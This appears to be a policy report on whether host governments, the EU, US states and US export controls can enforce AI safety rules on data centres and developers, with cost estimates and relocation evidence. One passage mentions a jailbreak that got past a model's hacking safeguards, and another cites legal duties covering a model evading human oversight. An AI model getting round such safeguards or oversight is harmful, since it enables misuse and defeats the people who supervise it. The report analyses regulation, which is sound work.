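| Alternatives for a company that leaves | Too few to replace most US capacity | The United States and other hosts | Nearby Nordic countries and the rest of the EU |

The United States has by far the strongest position. Almost three quarters of the world's AI compute is there, so a large developer couldn't move most of its work abroad. Even if it did, the US government would keep its authority over American companies and chips. This makes the United States a poor test of whether hosting alone gives leverage. A single state such as Texas is a better test, because a company could leave the state without leaving the country.

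The UAE has a lot of control over the site through its utilities and the Emirati company that builds the campus. It would have particular leverage over a developer that had put a large share of its newest chips there. But a serious dispute would put the UAE's chip supply at risk, and the country also depends on American military support in a dangerous region. The UAE can probably enforce rules that Washington favours or doesn't mind, but it would have much more trouble enforcing one that Washington opposed.

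Finland has the least leverage when it acts alone. If it set a costly rule, an operator could send its next chips to Sweden or Norway and use the existing site until the old ones wore out. If the EU set the same rule for every company selling in Europe, an operator that moved to Sweden would still face it, and one that moved to Texas would avoid it only for customers outside Europe. Finland's inspectors could then help enforce European law, but most of the pressure to comply would come from companies' need to sell in Europe.

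### Which safety rules can a host check on site?

A government can't make much use of its leverage if it can't tell whether a company is obeying. Some rules can be checked from physical evidence in the data center, while others cover tests and decisions made at the developer's offices, which may be on another continent.

| Safety rule | What an inspector can find at the site | What the host needs from companies |
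|---|---|---|
| Keep approved chips in place | The number of chips and their serial numbers | The supplier's delivery records |
| Protect model weights | Guards, locks and visitor logs | Access to computer systems to check encryption and copying rights |
| Verify customers' identities | Very little | The operator's contracts and payment records |
| Report large training runs | Power use that suggests heavy work | The operator's billing and technical data |
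| Test a model before release | Almost nothing | The developer's model, test results and staff |
| Report serious incidents | Fires, break-ins and power failures | The developer's knowledge of what the model did |
| Stop running a dangerous model | A way to cut power to the building | Help to find and remove one model |

The Gulf agreements mostly use rules from the upper half of the table. They cover chip diversion, security and customer identity, all of which inspectors and operators can check without studying a model. Washington may have chosen these rules because it was worried about China, but they are also among the easiest to enforce through a data centre.

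A host could still use its power over the site to demand evidence it can't collect there. The UAE might tell Heron's operator to stop running the model until the developer handed over its safety tests. The developer could respond with a report, but Emirati officials couldn't tell from the report whether it was complete or whether the developer had tested the version in use. To check, they or an outside evaluator would need access to the model and people able to test it.

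Switching off the whole building is a poor way to enforce a rule against one developer, because other customers may depend on the building. Ordering the operator to stop running Heron would be more precise, and the operator would have good reason to obey. But the developer could still run Heron on spare chips in Texas.

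## Can a government enforce safety rules on compute outside its borders?

A government can often enforce a safety rule on a model that runs abroad if the developer sells to the government's citizens, has its headquarters in the country or depends on chips the government controls. In June 2026 the US government used two of these links, nationality and export law, to make Anthropic take two models offline worldwide. Such links are much less effective against a foreign developer that uses its model only internally.

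### The EU regulates what companies sell there

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose AI model (one that, like Heron, can do many kinds of task) on the European market. The law firm Freshfields explains that the developer can be based anywhere. The Act also doesn't restrict where the developer trains or runs the model. Heron's developer would owe the same duties whether it served French hospitals from Abu Dhabi, Texas or Finland.

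The Act also covers companies abroad if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems (finished products built on models). If a firm in Dubai used Heron to score loan applications for a bank in Lyon, the Act could apply to the firm even if it had never sold software in Europe.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, publish a summary of the training data and follow a copyright policy. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. The security duty applies even if that infrastructure is outside the EU, such as in a Texas data center.

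European officials have no right to enter that building, but they can demand documents from the developer, or test the model through its ordinary interface or its source code. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the paperwork and answers the regulator's questions but doesn't hold the developer's money or machines.

The European Commission enforces these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the EU market. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is more than the $1.2 billion that the owner of a new 100-megawatt site would lose in a six-month move, based on the Carnegie model's figures. So the EU can threaten a developer that sells widely in Europe with at least as large a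 loss as a country hosting one such site can.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, two weeks after the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared. The Commission could not issue fines until a year later, so there has been little time for a test case.

An older example comes from Italy, whose data-protection authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after the company had added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Italy didn't need to host any of OpenAI's machines to get this result. The case shows that a market regulator can reach a foreign developer, but because these changes were cheap, it is much weaker evidence on whether the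 developer would accept an expensive safety rule.

### What ties a developer to an American state?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its main requirements are that certain developers publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new model available to others, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

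The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. Neither definition mentions California, and the law as written doesn't require a developer to have an office, a customer or a data centre there.

In practice, the US Constitution limits how far California can enforce its rules. A California court can judge an outside company only if the company has enough connection with the state. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the farms were elsewhere. That law applied only to pork sold in California, so a developer that trained in Texas and sold nothing to Californians would have a better argument against SB 53 than the pork producers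 had. The question rarely arises today because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California.

California's penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation. The 100-megawatt site in the Carnegie model earns that much in less than four hours. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties. A California Assembly committee analysis said the bill takes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

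California also has other laws it can use. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI, accusing the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public (California Attorney General's office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state calls the company a public nuisance, a legal claim that long predates AI. The suit concerns what OpenAI did while building its models as well as what it sold. California can easily sue OpenAI because the company is based in San Francisco, even though its best-known data centre is in Abilene, Texas.

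New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives location a slightly larger role. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A data centre in Buffalo that ran a copy of Heron would probably meet that test even if all its users were in Canada. In most cases the data centre would not change whether the act applied, because a developer of that size would have customers in New York anyway. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

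Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits could make it harder for a developer to publish a safety framework and then ignore it, and an auditor would gain little from the developer having a data centre in Illinois.

### How Washington got two models withdrawn

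On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from accessing the models unless the department granted a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone.

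Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop people from using a model for hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

Two weeks later, the department exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the danger of the technology reaching the wrong users.

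The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials have often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

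The legal basis was doubtful because export law controls the "release" of technology to foreigners, and someone who types a question into Fable never receives the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which officials advised companies that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. A bill in Congress would give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

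The best argument for the department rests on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, access to the model starts to look like a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. It compares the model to ordinary software in the form a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from software in that form, but the rules don't treat giving the runnable form to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

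No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after the models became available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Even so, this is the clearest example of a government controlling AI compute it doesn't host. The order applied wherever the models ran, so officials didn't need to find any data centres. If Heron had received the same letter, its machines in Abu Dhabi could have stayed on but lost access to the model, and the UAE would have had no say. Commerce relied on export law, but a Chinese developer could have ignored the letter. The order worked because Anthropic is an American company with offices, staff and bank accounts that American courts can reach.

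It was a poor model for a safety rule, though, because the department published no standard that Anthropic had failed and no test that it could pass. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer.

In early August the US government reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but didn't release it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The June episode supports that view, because American developers now know what the government can do to a developer that refuses.

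### When two governments give opposite orders

A company with its headquarters in one country and a site in another can receive conflicting orders from the two governments. The best precedent is a 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe. In June of that year, President Reagan barred the foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. The French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, had compressors ready to ship, and it delivered them after France ordered it to. The United States then cut the subsidiary off from American goods and technology, but lifted the sanctions that November, after several European governments had protested.

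The host government got its compressors in that case because they were finished and already on French soil. A host government would have a harder time with an AI model. It could order an operator to keep running a copy of Heron against Washington's wishes, but it couldn't make Washington allow updates or new chips.

American and European rules could conflict over safety testing. The AI Act lets the European Commission test a model, but the June letter barred access by every foreign national who lacked a licence. Under the letter's terms, a European official who wanted to test Fable 5 that month would have needed the US government's permission. In a conflict like this, a developer will probably obey the government that can harm it more. For an American developer that is usually the United States, so European inspectors may depend on American consent more than one would expect from reading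 the AI Act.

### Conditions on chips

The US government applies export controls to many chips that never pass through the United States. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export law to items made abroad using certain American technology. Nearly all advanced AI chips are made with such technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan.

The most ambitious use of this power, the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, never came fully into force. It set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and added a control on the weights of some advanced models. It would also have directly influenced where companies built. An American cloud company that wanted a general authorisation would have had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States, at least three quarters in the United States and close allies combined,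 and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it didn't formally remove most of it, including the control on model weights, until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. In the meantime, the government used narrower conditions. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case approval of some chip sales to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026). Total shipments there could not exceed half of the supplier's sales of the same product to American users. The buyer also had to screen its customers and stop unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely.

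Under the rule in force since 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s, or less than a thousandth of the Abilene site. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between buildings, because the rule combines the totals for data centres that function as one network.

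The rule also applies to chips after delivery. An operator in Malaysia that installed American chips for local customers may need a licence if it later transfers them to serve a large Chinese customer. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat gives Washington leverage because, although it can't easily switch off chips that are already in Malaysia, their owner will want new ones every few years.

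*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that AI chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because Lutnick judged that these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for buyers with an American parent company, which must be the end user or final recipient. Two neighbouring data centres in Johor could therefore face different rules if one has a parent company in Seattle and the other has one in Kuala Lumpur.

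The government could in principle also write safety duties for AI models into its licences, and it already has a way to punish operators who break them.

### Who enforces the rules, and with what?

| Rule | What ties a developer or operator to it | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Power to fine began in August 2026 |
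| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US export controls | Exporting or transferring chips or technology under US control | Commerce Department and federal prosecutors | Civil: usually twice the value of the transaction. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison | Withdrawal of two models in June 2026, and many earlier penalties |

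Export controls have by far the longest enforcement record. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei without a licence. Seagate had made the drives outside the United States, but the equipment it used brought them under the foreign direct product rule. The state AI laws carry much smaller penalties, so their force depends more on publicity and on the risk that a company's broken promise in a safety framework will help someone else sue it.

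### A model that nobody sells

Market rules are weak when a developer never puts its model on the market. Suppose Heron's developer trains a more capable successor in Abu Dhabi and lets only its own engineers use it. The successor could still do harm if someone stole it or if it attacked outside computers during a test. California's suit against OpenAI concerns this kind of conduct, namely the development and testing of models.

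The EU would probably have little authority over the successor, because the Act covers models that a developer places on the EU market and this one isn't for sale. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The exemption may be narrower than it looks. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a developer is exempt from the duties for purely internal use only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission would have a reasonable case for applying them if the successor secretly did much of the work behind a service that Europeans paid for, but a weak one if it only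 helped engineers write code and design experiments. A recital can guide a court's reading of the law but can't create a duty by itself.

The EU has somewhat more reach if a developer plans to sell the model there later. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen before training ends. But the developer can keep the model private, or delay a European release for a year while its own staff use it.

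SB 53 deals with internal use much better. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, whether or not it sells anything. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade human oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These duties apply to a San Francisco developer whether its model is in Abu Dhabi or Texas. However, the law doesn't require an outsider to check the assessments.

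American export law can also restrict which of a company's employees may use a model, as it did with Anthropic's foreign employees in June. But restricting access is not the same as requiring the company to test the model.

The gap is widest when the developer is also foreign. If an Emirati company trained a model in Abu Dhabi and used it only there, the EU would have no sale to regulate and California would have trouble getting the company into court. The machines, the company and probably most of the staff would be in the UAE. Hosting matters most in this case, but the UAE may have no rule to enforce, since it had no general AI safety law as of 2025. The United States could still threaten to withhold chips, but its current conditions for supplying them don't require safety tests.

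### Developers with nothing to seize

A government can fine a foreign company that has no office or money in the country, but it may never collect. Courts generally won't enforce another country's penalties, and no treaty requires them to do so for AI safety rules.

Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, shows what can happen when regulators fine a company outside their borders. Data regulators in France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022. France later added €5.2 million because the company hadn't shown that it was complying with the first decision. When the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that European law didn't apply to it. The Dutch regulator said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally responsible,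 which might at least affect where they travel.

A regulator has more options if the developer wants local users. In January 2025 the companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, told Italy's data regulator that they didn't operate in Italy. The regulator ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Apple and Google do a lot of business in Italy, so Italy's regulator can put pressure on them even when it can't pressure the developer.

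That approach can't take back a model whose weights are free to download, as DeepSeek's are. Anyone in Italy with suitable chips could still run a copy. The government would have to regulate the people and companies who used it. Data centres in Italy would also become useful for enforcement again, because a large public service needs a lot of machines somewhere.

### Ships and satellites

The law assigns a government to chips even when a company puts them at sea or in orbit to try to avoid all host governments.

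Within 12 nautical miles of the shore, a data centre is in the coastal state's territorial sea and generally under its law. Out to 200 nautical miles, the coastal state also has jurisdiction over fixed platforms built for economic purposes. On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the law of the country whose flag it flies. This gives owners some room to avoid stricter rules, because they can register ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia with which they have little other connection.

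In 2000 a company called HavenCo opened a data centre on Sealand, an old sea fort off the English coast whose owners call it an independent country. HavenCo promised freedom from most other countries' laws, but it attracted few customers and went offline in 2008. Britain doesn't recognise Sealand, and its territorial sea has included the fort since 1987.

Companies have less freedom from regulation in orbit than on the high seas. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 in November 2025, so the US government is responsible for supervising it. Inspectors can't visit the satellite, but a company that runs AI in orbit still needs a launch licence, radio frequencies and ground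 stations, all of which governments control.

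## Would strict safety rules drive compute elsewhere?

A safety rule that only costs money probably wouldn't drive AI compute elsewhere, because complying would cost very little compared with what a data centre earns, but a rule that left finished data centres waiting months for approval might. There is no direct evidence, because no government has yet imposed an expensive safety rule on the AI data centres in its territory. In 2024 Heim and colleagues called for research into how far companies would go to avoid oversight, but the best evidence still comes from factories, privacy law and chip controls.

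### A race to the bottom or to the top?

Some people expect a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to compete for AI investment. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a 2026 essay from the United Nations University, compares developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. If one country requires strict tests and another doesn't, a developer may move its work to the second. Governments that lose projects then have a reason to relax their own rules. The essay gives no example of a developer that has moved.

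Strict rules can also spread to other places instead of driving companies away. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", named after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers had to meet those limits to sell in a very large market, and other states later adopted them. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' habit of following EU rules worldwide because one product is cheaper to make than two. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) gives the example of the iPhone, which Apple now sells everywhere with the type of charging port the EU requires. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) also cites research finding that competition between governments can raise standards.

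A developer usually trains one AI model and sells it everywhere, much as Apple does with the iPhone, so if Heron's developer fixed a dangerous flaw to satisfy European regulators, American users would probably benefit too. But the developer could instead sell Heron in America and withhold it from Europe. Apple and Meta have both withheld AI models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation.

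Lancieri and colleagues doubt that a Brussels effect will happen with AI. They think governments care too much about controlling the technology to let another government's rules prevail, and they expect a patchwork of national rules with some cooperation between allies.

### Why companies rarely move to escape a rule

The same paper sets out a simple model in which a government first regulates conduct on its own territory. A company can then comply, leave the market, or "evade" the rule by moving the activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to serve its old customers. If companies evade, the government can tolerate it or extend its law to what they do abroad.

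Google evaded European copyright law with Google Books by scanning the books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" defence, and then letting Europeans search them. European law didn't cover scanning done in America.

If companies move compute abroad to avoid a rule, their government can extend the rule to cover their foreign data centres. An American court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. If a company spends two years building a data centre abroad to avoid a safety rule, its government may extend the rule in the same way before the site opens.

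Lancieri and colleagues describe evasion as relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond like this. Evasion is harder for a company with large physical assets, which a government can seize, than for one that sells a digital service. AI involves both physical assets and digital services.

The model also allows for havens, which are countries that attract companies with light rules. The jobs and exports those companies bring give the country a reason to keep its rules light. According to the paper, this happened in Ireland with technology companies. An AI haven would gain fewer permanent jobs from its data centres, and it would need chips that the US government can withhold.

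The paper supports its argument with selected cases and doesn't count how often companies move. Economists have done that for factories.

### Did environmental rules move factories?

In *Environmental Regulations and International Competitiveness*, Cherniwchan, Copeland and Taylor distinguish the pollution haven *effect* from the pollution haven *hypothesis*. The effect is that stricter environmental rules raise local producers' costs and make them less competitive. The hypothesis is the stronger claim that freer trade causes dirty industries to move to poor countries because the rules there are weak. The effect can exist even if the hypothesis is wrong, since good ports or skilled workers may matter more to a company than weak rules.

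The OECD's *Foreign direct investment and energy prices* tests whether stricter environmental policy leads companies to invest abroad, looking at 3,364 listed manufacturers in 24 rich countries from 1995 to 2008. It uses energy prices to represent environmental policy because most climate and air-pollution rules raise them. When energy at home became 1 percent more expensive relative to energy in China, a company's foreign assets grew by about 0.5 percent.

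Higher energy prices do lead companies to shift investment abroad, but the effect is small. The OECD estimates that a carbon tax of $55 a tonne would raise energy prices by about 20 percent and increase the share of companies' assets held abroad by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 27 percent. The sample includes only companies that already had foreign assets, and those companies should find it easiest to shift investment.

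Some other studies find significant effects, and others find none. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (2017), a review of this research, concludes that strict rules can affect where companies put their plants in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But it finds that these effects are small compared with general trends in production.

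Safety rules that only cost money should have even less effect on AI compute, because they would raise its costs by a much smaller percentage than a carbon tax raises a steel mill's. But this research mostly measures the effect of higher costs, so it provides little evidence about rules that make companies wait.

### Five million dollars a year or six months' wait

A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose a safety duty costs $5 million a year for a 100-megawatt site, to pay for tests, reports, guards and auditors. This figure is only illustrative. Over the Carnegie model's 12 years, at its discount rate of about 6 percent, the cost in today's money would be:

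$5 million × (1 − 1.06⁻¹²) ÷ 0.06 ≈ $42 million

That is about 0.4 percent of the site's $10 billion value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate almost the same loss, $43 million, from a 5 percent tariff on servers. A month's delay also costs about the same, roughly $45 million, based on $543 million for a full year.

Suppose that the duty costs nothing, but the operator can't switch on the finished site until officials have spent six months approving it. If a six-month delay costs half as much as a year's, it costs about $272 million, more than six times the cost of the annual duty over the site's whole life. The Carnegie model's own figure for six months is $353 million, more than eight times the duty's cost, though the model's discounting probably exaggerates it.

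| Rule for a 100-megawatt site | Cost over the site's life |
|---|---|
| Duty costing $5 million a year | $42 million |
| Six-month approval, at half the cost of a year's delay | $272 million |
| Six-month approval, by the Carnegie model's own figure | $353 million |

The six-month wait would do as much damage as an annual duty costing $32 million to $42 million. It may do more, because the chips would already be installed, and about $3 billion of equipment would lose value while it sat idle.

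A government could avoid most of this cost by reviewing the site during construction. It could also require approval for the model instead of the building, so the chips could run older models while officials tested the new one. The developer would still lose sales if the new model came out late, but this would happen wherever its chips were, so it would have no reason to move the data centre.

### What would compliance really cost?

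Published estimates suggest that $5 million a year for each 100 megawatts is generous. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft then being negotiated for general-purpose models. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for three to five months, at San Francisco salaries, and would fail its first outside evaluation and need a second.

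| | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra internal tests | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €824,000 | about €1.4 million |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The Future Society, a non-profit that used these figures to argue for stricter rules, calls them back-of-the-envelope calculations. The figures leave out safety work that developers were already doing, and tests have become more demanding since 2023, so the cost is probably higher now. But there is a lot of room for error, because at $5 million for each 100 megawatts, a developer that used a gigawatt would pay $50 million a year, about 30 times the estimate for the largest model.

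The American figures come from a critic of regulation. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) looks at a proposed rule that would have required companies to report large models and clusters to the Commerce Department every quarter. Officials expected reporting to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups said this was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Even the highest estimate, which covers a whole company, is less than a fifth of $5 million.

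Rinehart also warns that AI legislation could cost the American economy billions of dollars. His largest estimates are for California's rules on privacy and automated decisions, which could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, while a safety law for the most advanced models would apply to very few.

None of these estimates includes the cost of delaying a launch. The Future Society allows more than five months for the extra internal tests on the largest model. Paying staff to run them would be a tiny expense for the developer of such a large model, but the lost sales could be much larger if the law made it wait for the results before launching.

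### What would a move escape?

If Heron's developer moved its computing from Texas to Abu Dhabi, it would escape some rules but not others.

| What the duty attaches to | Example | Would moving the computing escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | California's SB 53 | No, unless the company also left |
| The sale | The EU's AI Act | No, unless the developer stopped selling in Europe |
| The operator | Checks on cloud customers | Often, unless the operator's home country applied the rule abroad |
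| The site | Approval before switch-on | Yes |
| Work done on the territory | Copyright rules on training | Often |

Existing AI safety laws mostly apply to the developer or the sale. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under the laws that passed, a developer would not avoid its duties by moving its chips abroad.

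Leaving altogether would be much more expensive. A company would have to move its headquarters, and probably many of its researchers, to escape rules that apply to developers based in the jurisdiction. If the rules apply to sales, it would have to give up its customers there.

A strict rule could still shift AI compute even if no developer relocated. If American developers had to meet costly duties and Chinese developers didn't, American developers might lose customers, and new data centres would then go wherever their rivals built. A rule that applies to sales in a market reduces this risk because it covers foreign and domestic developers alike, but it can't protect American developers from losing customers in other countries.

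### Privacy laws may have attracted data centres

The most detailed study of how rules affect data-centre building found that strict laws may have increased it. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, studied laws that limit the transfer of personal data to other countries. They used an AI model to grade the text of each law from 0 (no restrictions) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer), and checked a large sample of the grades by hand. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, scored 4.

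Between 2010 and 2024, 63 countries adopted a law at least that strict. The researchers compared data centre openings in those countries before and after adoption with openings in countries that hadn't yet adopted one.

In larger economies, about 1.2 more data centres opened each year after the law changed, an increase of 40 percent. There was no measurable change in smaller economies. The estimate for all countries together was 0.8 more a year, but the margin of error runs from about 1.6 fewer to about 3.3 more. These countries would have had about 15 percent fewer data centres without the laws, according to the paper, but that figure relies on the same imprecise estimate.

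Further checks support the result for larger economies. The laws didn't affect crypto mining sites, which don't process personal data. Nearby countries didn't gain or lose data centres, though the test couldn't detect a shift between distant places such as Europe and the United States.

Other research has found that the GDPR led companies to use less computing, which seems to contradict this. Kässi and Lehdonvirta use a model to show how both can be true. In the model, the law requires companies to do a certain share of their computing at home, where it costs more. If computing costs $1.00 abroad and $1.20 at home, and companies must now do half of it at home, the average price rises to $1.10. If companies then use 17 percent less computing, the amount they do at home still rises from zero to about 41 percent of their original total. If computing at home cost far more, total use could fall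 so much that a stricter law would reduce computing at home too.

So a government with a large market can have strict rules and still attract data centres, at least when building locally makes it easier to comply. Companies can test a model anywhere, so a duty to test doesn't give them that reason to build locally. The study also counts buildings without considering their size, and most of them weren't built for AI. It is good evidence that strict regulation doesn't always drive data centres away, but it doesn't show that safety rules would attract them.

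### Chinese developers look abroad for chips

American chip controls have had a clearer effect on where developers do their computing. Chinese developers have used data centres in other countries to run their work on advanced chips that the United States won't let companies sell to China. This shows that developers will move work abroad when a rule blocks something they need and renting it there is easier than doing without it.

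Chip controls are a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary safety rule, which a developer can meet by paying for more tests or paperwork. A Chinese developer can't get the restricted chips at home that way. The crypto miners who left China after the 2021 ban also had no way to comply and stay legally.

Washington's November 2026 licence rule followed the last step of the model in *AI regulation*, so it is now harder to avoid American control by moving the work abroad.

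### OpenAI's pause in Britain

Developers rarely say publicly that regulation changed where they built. OpenAI came close to saying so in April 2026, when it paused Stargate UK, a plan to run its models on chips at several British sites. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment.

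The regulation in question was about copyright, not safety, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*. The British government had planned to let developers train on copyrighted works without permission, but it backed away after musicians and other artists protested. Copyright is one of the few areas where moving can help a developer, because copyright law generally depends on where the copying takes place. Lancieri and colleagues note that it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU, and this uncertainty gives developers a reason to train elsewhere.

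But copyright may not have been the main reason for the pause. A former senior government technology official told Computer Weekly that OpenAI was probably also limiting its risks before selling shares to the public, and might have been putting pressure on ministers. A Liberal Democrat peer called the regulatory explanation "laughable" because other European countries have similar copyright problems.

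OpenAI also had little to abandon at Stargate UK. It had talked of using up to 8,000 Nvidia GPUs at first, and perhaps 31,000 later. The only named site, Cobalt Park in north-east England, had about 35 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and nobody had applied for permission to expand it. OpenAI apparently never visited the site before the announcement, according to a Guardian investigation described in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026). 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026) cites official records showing that neither OpenAI nor its British partner, Nscale, met the local authorities. Nscale said one of its executives had visited the area.

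In October 2026, Microsoft left a British AI data-centre project because of delays in getting electricity, as Patrizio (2026) reported in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*. That decision fits better with what companies usually say about choosing sites.

### Governments may give way before anyone moves

The fear that companies might move can be enough to weaken a law, so a race to the bottom can happen even if none do. Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies used the international race in AI to press California's governor to veto SB 1047. Legislators then weakened the state's next attempt, SB 53. According to the California Assembly analysis, they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

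It is hard to know how much of this came from fear of losing investment. Legislators might also have decided that the audits were premature or that the lower threshold would cover companies that posed little risk.

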